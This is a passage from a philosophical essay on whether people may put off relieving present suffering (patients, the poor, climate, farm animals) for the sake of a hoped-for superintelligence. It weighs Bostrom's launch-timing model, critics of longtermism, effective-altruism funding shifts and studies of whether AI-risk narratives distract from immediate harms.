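Some of his reasons concern what people can know. Those who suffer can describe their misery, so people can agree fairly easily on the worst evils. But people know the ideal society only from dreams, and science can't settle which ideal is right. Planners who need decades to reach their ideal therefore have to suppress rival ideals and prevent anyone from changing the goal on the way. If the goal does change, the sacrifices already made may have led in the wrong direction. Yudkowsky changed his goal in this way when he retreated from the Interim logic, though the early Singularitarians were mostly libertarians and had no wish to suppress anyone.

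But Popper's own examples involve some waiting. A new school of medicine treats hardly anyone until its first students qualify, and patients who die in those years gain nothing from it. So he can't have meant that a society must relieve all its present misery before it invests in anything. The evils on Yudkowsky's list, such as torture, illiteracy and old age, are also concrete enough for Popper. The difference is that people know medical schools produce doctors, while in 2000 nobody knew whether the Singularity Institute would produce anything.

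*Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* also replies that fully minimising suffering would require the "utopian" planning that Popper hated. That is probably true of ending all suffering, but Popper hoped only to make life "a little less terrible" in each generation. When he rejected appeals to large numbers, he was objecting to trading one person's misery for another's happiness, so a reader could agree with him and still count the misery of future people. Such a reader could weigh preventing a catastrophe against the clinic, but not a promise of endless growth.

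### Whether a vast future makes present suffering negligible

Another way to dismiss the patients is to say that their suffering is too small to matter. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) reports a 1993 exchange in which the roboticist Hans Moravec came close to this. When the writer Mark Dery asked about the social and economic effects of the robots Moravec foresaw, Moravec called those effects largely irrelevant and compared people to a spent rocket stage that drops away while the rest flies on. He said that life on Earth had always included "unhappy lives, horrible deaths, and failed projects", and that what counted in the long run was what remained. Dery objected that he wouldn't compare failed reptiles to people at the bottom of society, and Moravec replied that he would.

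Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several of the Extropians, adds that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, so the exchange is poor evidence of Moravec's considered opinion. Still, Goertzel thought it revealed a dangerous attitude towards people who would not make the next evolutionary step. He also noticed how little the Extropians wrote about how wealth from new technology would reach the disadvantaged, which made him wonder how seriously they took that part of their philosophy.

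Moravec's reasoning proves too much. If the length of the future makes one horrible death unimportant, it also makes a massacre unimportant, along with all the happiness in the world today. The same would be true after the Singularity, since the first thousand years would be negligible beside the next billion, and nobody's suffering would matter until the last few years of the universe. The mistake is to infer that suffering is small because it is small compared with the whole future, when a kidney stone hurts just as much whether the patient has 50 years ahead of him or 50,000.

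An advocate of deferral doesn't have to make this mistake. She can say that the patient's pain matters exactly as much as he thinks it does, and that something else matters more. This position is much more humane, but it could still justify spending every spare dollar elsewhere, which would leave the patient without a clinic.

Recent critics have made this complaint about longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority. Crary (2023) argues that longtermism draws attention away from humans and animals who are suffering now, and that its supporters are "shockingly dismissive" of hazards that could kill huge numbers of people without threatening humanity's survival. An earlier critique by Phil Torres, Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), opens with an example. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had told an interviewer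 that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario. As a classification, this may well be correct. But for a donor who funds only existential risks, the classification decides whether the victims of an ordinary heatwave get any help. (How far money and attention have actually moved is a separate matter, which depends on evidence about donors and institutions.)

The philosopher Peter Singer took up Torres's point in a column that Common Dreams (2021) republished. He agreed that a focus on existential risk can shrink other problems to almost nothing, and added that it can provide a rationale for almost anything that improves humanity's odds. He compared this to Marx's vision of communism, which gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. Singer did not suggest that anyone now writing about the far future would condone atrocities, but he noted that Marx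 hadn't expected a reign of terror either. The comparison is a fair warning about what followers may use an enormous goal to justify, but it doesn't show that the goal is bad.

His remedy was to look for ways of reducing the risk of extinction that also help people now. He wrote that helping people out of poverty and into education is about as likely as anything else to improve the outcome if this is the decisive period in history, and will have been good even if it isn't. Prindle Institute (2022) quotes him in answer to the charge of fanaticism and suggests that more just societies with better values, whose members can realise their potential, may be more able and willing to respond well to a crisis.

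However, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best way to help people now were also the best way to influence a superintelligence. A girl who starts school in 2027 will finish around 2039, so her education could affect a Singularity in 2080 but not one in 2031. Singer's claim that the help will have been good anyway is much safer, because it doesn't depend on when the Singularity happens. His claim gives the woman a reason to divide her money between the two causes, though she still has to decide how much to give each.

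### A clear conscience

Yudkowsky's *Principles* also provoke a complaint about character. After listing the world's evils, Yudkowsky writes that he can look any abused child, starving beggar or cancer patient in the eye. Adapting a phrase from Douglas Adams, he says that he lives without the background guilt of being alive in Western civilisation. He recommends the feeling to others: "All you have to do is try to help save the world."

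In one way this is the opposite of indifference. Yudkowsky thought that most people cope with the daily deaths by not thinking about them, because they fear the thought would crush them. He could think about the deaths because he was working to end them. Guilt doesn't help people who are suffering, and a surgeon who has operated all day need not feel guilty about the patients in other hospitals. If Yudkowsky honestly believed he was doing the most useful work he could, he seems entitled to the same peace of mind.

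A surgeon finds out whether her patients recover, but nobody could check the results of Yudkowsky's work for years. His clear conscience required only that he try, so a mistaken plan would have eased his mind just as well. In 1998 he had wanted to build a superintelligence without giving it any human goals, a plan he later rejected as folly, and he could have looked the same beggar in the eye while carrying it out. A belief that removes guilt is also pleasant to hold, which is a reason to check it more carefully than most.

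The woman might tell one of the patients that she spent the money on research that may end his disease after his death. That would be honest, but he wouldn't have to accept it. It would help if she could add that she was sorry, meaning that he had a good claim on her that she didn't meet. She can regret this without thinking she did wrong. Under the Interim logic she would have nothing to regret, because his recovery had no value of its own.

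### Dissent within the movement

Some people who shared the Singularitarians' hopes also doubted that other work could wait. In October 2001, Yudkowsky was telling the Extropians list that its aim was a matter of technology, not of founding new communities. Samantha Atkins (2001) replied in *Re: Posthuman Politics* that she did not believe technology alone would take people beyond their present conditions and dangers, though she allowed that this might put her outside the list's mainstream. She thought a good deal of personal and social change was also necessary. She responded to his exercise of imagining a 2008 deadline by remarking, "You can only dance as fast as you can," though she found the exercise worthwhile.

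Atkins's point matters to people who were suffering at the time, although she did not mention them. If a good outcome depends partly on how people treat one another, work on social problems is part of preparing for the Singularity. Premise 5, that effort spent on other goals is lost to the Singularity, would then be false for much of that work.

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist (not the Paul Hughes who had argued with Yudkowsky in 1998), was much harsher in *The Politics of Transhumanism*. He wrote that Extropians usually dismissed possible catastrophes as easy to remedy or as acceptable risks given the rewards. He described the Singularity as a "techno-Rapture" for alienated and relatively powerless enthusiasts. He thought it appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action, and that it would raise up a technically skilled elite and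 most likely wipe out everybody else.

Yudkowsky answered Hughes on the list in January 2002. He responded to the charge of waving off dangers by saying that he had probably been the most worried participant in the list's debate about runaway nanotechnology. On religion, he said that people had believed in winged angels long before the Wright brothers flew, and that Hughes had to deal with the technical arguments before explaining the belief as a religious impulse. On collective action, he asked what people at the Singularity Institute were supposed to be doing, "knitting sweaters?" He added that the Institute's literature and his own *Principles* contradicted the claim about an elite. He could think of only two people who had agreed with anything like it, and said that those who did soon ended up on the margins.

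Yudkowsky made the stronger case in the exchange about collective action and the elite. He was also right about the angels, and his reply works against careless uses of Herzen and Popper, since resembling the promises of a religion or a revolution doesn't make a forecast false. But the complaint about neglect can hold even if the forecast is true. Someone could have excellent technical reasons to expect a Singularity in ten years and still owe something to a man who will die in two. Yudkowsky's evidence that he took dangers seriously also concerned possible extinction rather than who suffers in the meantime.

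### Bostrom's count of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who already exist, so his argument does not sacrifice them for future generations. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some drastic change everyone now alive will die too.

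His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

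(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

The risk is acceptable whenever it is below about 97 per cent. That threshold depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the greatest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe falls by a tenth each year. The average person has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any year of waiting. Bostrom's formula balances the two, and waiting another year is roughly worthwhile while

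safety gained that year > chance of dying that year × chance that a launch would succeed.

If the risk of killing everyone starts at 50 per cent, people should wait about nine years and then launch, when the risk is still about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, they should wait about eight months.

Bostrom adds that diminishing returns to extra years of life favour waiting longer, while a better quality of life after launch favours launching sooner. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

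A single launch date suits some people much better than others. With the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's formula puts the best launch at a risk as high as 82 per cent for a patient who expects to live two more years, and at 13 per cent for a healthy young person who expects sixty. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and can't wait for better odds. The best date is therefore earlier still on a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off. He thinks people in poor countries can expect fewer remaining years on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger.

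Bostrom considers one view that would reverse this, that a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little. The young would then have the most to lose from a disaster, and the old would have little to gain from success. He rejects this view, partly because old people seem not to share it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

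This is a serious reply to critics who say that enthusiasts for superintelligence ignore the worst off. But the launch date in the model is chosen for the average person. If the launch comes in nine years, a patient who expects to live two has only about a 1 per cent chance of being alive for it. The model also doesn't address whether the woman should fund the clinic.

Counting only existing people in fact makes the case for the clinic much stronger. The usual comparison values a life saved by bednets at about 50 years, as though the person were bound to miss the Singularity. But someone whom the nets keep alive may live to see it and get the thousand years too. Suppose a donation to AI work raises the chance of success by e for N people, and the same money spent on nets saves n people, each with a chance s of reaching a good Singularity. If everyone who reaches it gains T years, the AI work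 is worth more only when

e × N × T > n × s × T.

T cancels, so the length of the future no longer favours either side. For $8,000, e × N is 8 in 100 billion times 8 billion people, or 0.64. The nets save two people, and if each has the 40 per cent chance assumed earlier for the woman, n × s is 0.8. The nets therefore do slightly better, even before counting the ordinary years they add. This comparison is a reconstruction, though, and its figures are too rough for such a small difference to be decisive. On an impersonal view, AI work does much better, because success would also benefit everyone who might live later. But an advocate who promises thousand-year lives to people now alive has a strong reason to keep them alive until the Singularity.

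Medicine could also reduce the harm of delaying superintelligence out of caution. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, even without superintelligence. It might then make sense to postpone the launch for fifty years, because most of them could expect to live that long.

Bostrom's model deliberately leaves out future generations and the moral status of digital minds. He mentions animal suffering in his introduction, but his equations count only people. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing research into secret military programmes, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

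In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds these qualifications infuriating. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusion as merely what one perspective implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for a later time that may never come. He also objects that the model measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. It has no place for his own concern for future generations, for example. He expects that most people would find it outrageous to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years.

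Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population, though not everyone, should agree before anyone takes such a step. The surgery comparison supports him, because operating on an unwilling patient is assault, however good the odds. Bostrom could reply that nobody consented to dying of old age either, and that a majority vote to wait would bind even the patient with two years to live. A vote wouldn't satisfy everyone, but it would at least give the people whose lives are at risk a say.

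### If a Singularity multiplied suffering

Bostrom's model also omits outcomes in which people live on in misery, which matter to anyone whose main concern is suffering. It gives life after a successful launch a positive value and treats failure as death. But a technology that could keep people healthy for 1,400 years could presumably also keep them in pain for that long. A ruler might use it to punish opponents, companies might create vast numbers of digital workers who could suffer, and humans might take factory farming to other planets.

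Adding such an outcome changes the threshold considerably. Let y be the chance that people live for 1,400 years in a state where each year is k times as bad as an ordinary year is good. The launch is then worthwhile when

1 − x − y − k × y > 40 / 1,400.

If k is 10, a chance of about 9 per cent of the miserable future is enough to make the launch a bad bet, even if nobody dies and every other outcome is wonderful. Someone with a suffering-focused view, who puts preventing suffering well above creating happiness, would tolerate only a much smaller chance. She would also give little weight to a calculation that let one person's delight make up for another's torment.

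This view undermines a comforting thought behind deferral, that the people who suffer before the Singularity will be among the last who have to. But it doesn't necessarily favor the clinic. If the worst futures are bad enough, preventing them might be more urgent than treating today's patients. Someone who thought so would still pass over the clinic, but for a different kind of work on the Singularity. She would have to defend her choice against the same objections, though her aim would be to spare future victims rather than to help future beneficiaries.

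### Duty, permission and indifference

Some people who pass over a clinic for the sake of the Singularity may believe in a duty to defer, meaning that everyone able to help with the Singularity ought to put it first, and that a donor who pays for a clinic instead does wrong. This duty holds only if much of the argument is sound. The donor's money must make a real difference, and it must be right to add up tiny chances of benefit to billions of people. On the figures for bednets, the two causes do roughly equal good for people now alive, so the case for the duty also depends on counting people who may never exist.

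A permission to specialise requires much less justification. On this view, the woman may spend her evenings on AI safety, just as a nurse may spend hers on one ward. She needs reasonable grounds for thinking the work useful, but she doesn't have to show that it beats every alternative. The patients' suffering still matters just as much, and she can admire the people who pay for the clinic.

The permission doesn't excuse her from looking after her own child, or from helping a man who collapses on the stairs outside her office, since calling an ambulance takes a few minutes and nobody else may be there. It also depends on other people doing the other work, as in the division of labour that Aaronson favoured. If she persuaded every donor in the district to follow her example, nobody would open the clinic, and she could no longer say that she was only doing her share.

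Indifference is the view that the patients' suffering doesn't matter. Moravec voiced it, if only for the sake of argument, and Yudkowsky was implicitly committed to it for as long as he accepted the Interim logic. The case for deferral doesn't support indifference, because nobody can intend to return to a goal she thinks is worthless. If the woman has put off ending disease rather than stopped caring about it, she still has a reason to relieve it now whenever doing so takes little time or money.

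An easy request would show the difference. Suppose the clinic already has its money and needs only her signature on a planning form. A specialist would sign at once, and so would nearly anyone who believed in a duty to defer, since ten minutes won't delay a superintelligence. An indifferent person would see no reason to sign. If the government then proposed to close the clinic and spend its budget on AI research, someone who believed in the duty might well approve, while the specialist could oppose it alongside the patients.

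## What people and institutions have put off in practice

The government that closes a clinic to pay for AI research is hypothetical, and real cases are less clear. Nate Soares has stopped saving for retirement, but he bears that loss himself. Torres and Singer worried about losses to other people. Those are harder to trace because a cause can lose money or workers without anyone saying that it must wait.

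Deferral is a matter of degree. An executive who says AI will solve a problem may not act any differently, in which case the remark is only rhetoric. A foundation that gives its next million dollars to AI safety while maintaining its health grants has shifted its spending at the margin. Full deferral would mean doing nothing more for a goal until after the Singularity.

### Climate and the bet on AI

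Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came close to recommending deferral in October 2024. He was speaking at a conference of a think tank that he funds, according to the technology newsletter Disconnect. He mentioned measures such as better batteries and power lines, as Windows Central's *Former Google CEO says AI firms should build data centers* reported, but he expected AI's energy demand to swamp conservation efforts. When the presenters asked whether the industry could meet that demand without disregarding conservation goals, he replied, according to Business Insider, that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it."

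The claim that AI will help with climate change is much weaker than this. Brandt and Lesser (2023), who were Google's chief sustainability officer and the global chair of Boston Consulting Group, wrote in Fortune that policies enabling AI might be among the most effective climate measures available. They expected AI to help cut emissions significantly within the decade. Someone could agree with this and still want a limit on what data centres emit. In a September 2024 essay quoted by Elsayed-Ali (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI made a longer-term forecast, listing "fixing the climate" among the future triumphs of abundant intelligence. That forecast doesn't imply that anyone should stop cutting emissions in the meantime.

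Schmidt's conclusion also depends on the premise that constraining AI would do the climate more harm than good. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving AI unconstrained adds 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for ten years, or 2 billion tonnes in all. If there is an even chance that AI then finds a way to avoid or remove emissions, that method would have to save 4 billion tonnes for the expected savings to match the added emissions. This total should include only savings that a slower and cleaner expansion of AI would not have provided.

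His remark that the world will miss its climate goals anyway is a poor reason to emit more, because a country that narrowly misses its target does less damage than one that misses it by a lot.

Critics mostly attacked Schmidt's motives and the effect of his words. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, pointed out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies, and asked whether AI is valuable enough to society to justify the bet. Disconnect complained that he was letting the industry off the hook for its rising emissions. Elsayed-Ali puts the increases at 48 per cent for Google and 29 per cent for Microsoft, although both companies often publicise their use of AI for sustainability.

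But the companies were building data centres before Schmidt spoke, and he no longer ran Google by then. He argued for putting off climate limits, but there is no sign that anyone did so because of his remarks. He also proposed delegating the climate problem to AI rather than deferring it.

### Money for health and for AI safety

Grants are better evidence than speeches. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, is a natural place to look for diversion, because its funders compare causes directly and many of them expect transformative AI soon. (Transformative AI is AI that would drastically change economies and societies.)

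Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimated that the movement's organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. Roughly half went to global health, 30 per cent to reducing global catastrophic risks, 10 per cent to animal welfare and 5 per cent to climate change. Catastrophic risks had received about 20 per cent in 2024, so their funding rose from around $240 million to $600 million. That category covers AI and other risks, such as pandemics.

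Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest of these funders. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), that spending is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026.

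The same funder, Coefficient Giving, has also increased its funding of health programmes for the poor, so those figures don't by themselves show that AI is taking money from the poor. In July 2026 it raised its commitment for the year to the programmes that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, as announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and had already passed $400 million by the middle of 2026. It expects to approach or exceed $1 billion for the year, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

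Coefficient Giving could increase funding for both AI safety and GiveWell because its total budget grew. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), it expected the original $175 million to be a little over a tenth of its 2026 giving, which implies a total somewhat under $1.75 billion. AI safety and GiveWell alone now account for about $2 billion.

Coefficient Giving calls the increase for GiveWell a one-off surge. It is making the increase mainly because it expects far more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and others, and wants charities to be large enough to use it. It warns that this money depends on some extremely volatile assets and may never arrive. Some of it may come from the AI boom. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Eric Dalva objected to the $1 billion because he expected donations to causes such as AI and biosecurity to achieve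 much more over ten years. Someone replying to him mentioned money pending from Anthropic and doubted that the commitment took anything away from those causes.

A secondary reason for the surge is the same forecast that led Singularitarians to put off other goals. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures generally expect that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for health aid. They conclude that a fixed sum for global health should be spent faster now. A bed net bought in 2027 may save a child who would otherwise die before that wealth arrives, while the same money kept until 2045 might go to people who no longer need it.

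These figures are strong evidence against the claim that AI safety has cut health funding at these organisations, but we can't tell from them what health programmes would have received if nobody had worried about AI. Coefficient Giving now funds health work that saves a year of healthy life for about $100, so its $1 billion for AI safety would buy up to 10 million such years. The number would be lower in practice, because the price rises as charities use up the cheapest opportunities, and Good Ventures might have kept some of the money. But Coefficient Giving's chief executive concedes in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions".

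Poor data can easily make it look as if funding has been diverted from other causes. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) at first reported that AI and other long-term priorities were squeezing global health. Readers then supplied missing figures, including grants that funders had not yet published, and its author withdrew some of the conclusions. In the corrected data, GiveWell's funding held steady while the movement's total grew. Moore found the opposite trend in funding outside Coefficient Giving, where global health's share rose from about 60 to 70 per cent in 2025.

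Cuts in government aid are a more obvious threat to health programmes. About $50 million of GiveWell's grants in the first half of 2026 went to urgent needs created by those cuts. More than four million young children still die each year in low- and lower-middle-income countries. GiveWell calculates that about seven-eighths of child deaths in poorer countries would not happen if death rates there matched those in rich countries, and even a funder that has deferred nothing is not preventing most of these deaths.

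### Careers

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, has gone further than the funders. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would do little or no research on careers outside AI and accepted that other causes would be more neglected as a result. In July 2026 it stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change.

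In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager explains the second decision. The manager thinks transformative AI could quite plausibly arrive within five years, is quite likely by 2040, and probably won't go well by default. Because the change is so close, the manager argues, making it go well is the most important thing anyone can do for human health and animal welfare. This is premise 1's claim that superintelligence is the best means to other goals, and it has changed which jobs people see on the board.

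The job board still lists junior jobs in those fields, mainly because they teach skills that people can later use in work on AI. A young graduate may take a post at a malaria charity to fight malaria, but 80,000 Hours now values the post largely as a step toward making AI go well. The manager acknowledges that the charities value these jobs differently.

The manager also grants that work outside AI remains much more tractable, but thinks AI's urgency and importance outweigh this. The forecast is uncertain, however, and if transformative AI comes in 2040, someone who starts running a vaccination programme in 2027 has 13 years to save children before then. Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours referred to AGI by 2030 on its strategy page, but it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

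The effect on charities is probably small so far. Since the change of strategy in 2025, about 88 per cent of the job board's users have clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, and 8 per cent only or mostly on other jobs. The board also links to other boards that still advertise the other jobs. However, people who wanted those jobs may already have left, and nobody has published figures on how many experienced applicants the charities have lost.

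For the health and animal movements, this is a shift at the margin. Within 80,000 Hours' own work, it is the nearest case to full deferral, though the organisation doesn't promise to return to malaria after the transition and still says that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI. Many effective altruists want effort spread more broadly. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that at least half the respondents to the movement's 2024 survey thought each major cause should receive significant resources or more.

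### Gloor's case for putting AI first

Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that people who care mainly about reducing suffering should put AI first. Gloor accepts that poverty, mental illness and factory farming cause a great deal of suffering now, and that altruists know of cost-effective ways to reduce it. But he expects the far future to contain vastly more suffering, and he thinks it unlikely that the best way to reduce suffering over the next few decades is also the best way to reduce it over all future time.

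Nobody can predict the far future in detail, so Gloor looks for levers, which are institutions or agents that will keep responding to events long after someone has influenced them. The founders of the League of Nations, for example, failed to prevent the next war but helped shape the United Nations. A superintelligence would be a far more lasting lever because it would have reason to protect its goals from change. The goals people gave it might govern events for millions of years, while the effects of ordinary reforms "dilute" as societies change. A superintelligence would also probably settle space, so more would depend on its goals than on any government's.

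This argument doesn't require hope of a utopia. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from a few very bad scenarios, much as most war deaths come from a few very large wars. An AI might, for example, simulate the evolution of animals many times, including the pain. He thinks a universe full of unfeeling machines, with all humans dead, would be much better than these scenarios.

However, the two groups he addresses may need to support different work. Gloor warns that an AI with "half-right" values might fill space with sentient minds and fail to notice that many of them were miserable. People who hope for utopia will usually welcome progress towards giving an AI human values, but those who want above all to prevent suffering have to ask whether partial success could be worse than complete failure. A donor who moves her money from hens to AI safety in general still has to answer that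 question.

Gloor explains why an AI's goals matter but does not show that a particular donor can influence them. He admits that human values may not affect those goals if researchers can't work out how to build them in. He wants altruists to choose projects by their long-term consequences, especially in futures that a superintelligence controls, but he does not ask everyone to work on AI directly. He does not propose helping today's hens later, so he is arguing for a different priority rather than for deferral.

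### Animals: wait, hurry or change plans

Animal advocates have discussed the timing more openly than anyone else. In *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, Jamie Harris (2025) listed several responses for people who think transformative AI could arrive by about 2030. The responses cover nearly every position from deferral to its opposite, and Harris rejected only carrying on as usual without thinking about AI.

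One argument for waiting, which Harris credits to Kevin Xia and Benjamin Hilton, is that greater wealth and cheaper meat substitutes may make campaigns more effective later. On this view, groups should recruit and build capacity now instead of seeking immediate results. Harris doubts this, because advocates may now have an unusual chance to influence what happens after AI transforms the world.

Other advocates want results sooner, reasoning that if nobody can predict or influence what happens to animals after the transition, only results that come before it should count. Many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference, which may be too slow. Harris gives the Shrimp Welfare Project, which works with farmers to introduce more humane slaughter, as an example of a faster approach.

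Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance each year that AI upends farming and makes existing reforms irrelevant. A reform that starts helping animals in four years then has a 52 per cent chance (0.85⁴) of starting in time, so it has to help almost twice as many animals a year to match one that starts today. A campaign covering a whole country's hens might easily do that.

Harris is least optimistic about hurrying, because it could leave factory farming more entrenched when transformative AI arrives. Ending factory farming before then might matter much more in the long run than a few years of relief for animals.

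Other proposals would change the plans themselves. AI might soon make meat grown from cells cheaper than ordinary meat, but this would help few animals in Europe if the European Union had already banned cell-grown meat, and such a ban could last for decades. Campaigners could oppose bans now, or make sure that the new meat satisfies religious dietary rules. Other campaigners are trying to influence AI systems by producing training data that encourages concern for animals or by testing models for that concern. Harris warns that models that seem too pro-animal might provoke a public backlash. Some advocates might also switch from animal work to AI safety or the welfare of AI systems, as Harris has partly done.

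The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on AGI and animals in March 2026. Advocates still disagree about whether factory farming could survive transformative AI. Some think the technology would change the world too much for anything like today's farms to remain, in which case a law that takes effect in 2035 may be worthless. Others expect a slow, uneven transition in which current tastes and laws persist, and the same law could protect animals for decades. Some who have examined the new proposals think few are ready for funding and see no case yet for radical change.

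So far the debate has led people to shift their emphasis more than to abandon other goals. Coefficient Giving is significantly increasing its funding for both farm animal welfare and AI in 2026. According to its chief executive's letter, its grants have improved the lives of more than three billion farm animals, largely by getting companies to make commitments about their suppliers. Some advocates take short timelines as seriously as Singularitarians do, but see them as a reason to hurry rather than wait.

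### Experiments on distraction

Talk of distant catastrophe might push a present problem out of people's minds even if nobody consciously defers it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

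Participants in three groups read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, depending on the group. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed mainly in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be.

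The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

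In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. In the larger third study, ratings were slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. The experiments therefore give no consistent evidence of distraction, but they don't rule out a small effect on how serious present harms seem.

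They also measured answers right after participants had read five headlines, and years of such headlines might have a different effect. The immediate harms were those caused by AI, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, so the results provide little evidence about concern for malaria or caged hens. A promise that AI will soon cure disease or fix the climate might also encourage deferral more than a warning that AI may kill everyone.

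*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the distraction argument on other grounds. Investment in AI and worry about extinction both grew after ChatGPT appeared, so the worry may not have caused the investment. The paper accepts that talk of existential risk could distract people somewhat if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't yet exist, and explicitly plays down present harms.

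Institutions may behave differently from survey participants. A participant can rate both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, but a regulator with one free inspector has to choose which to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings do not settle what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.
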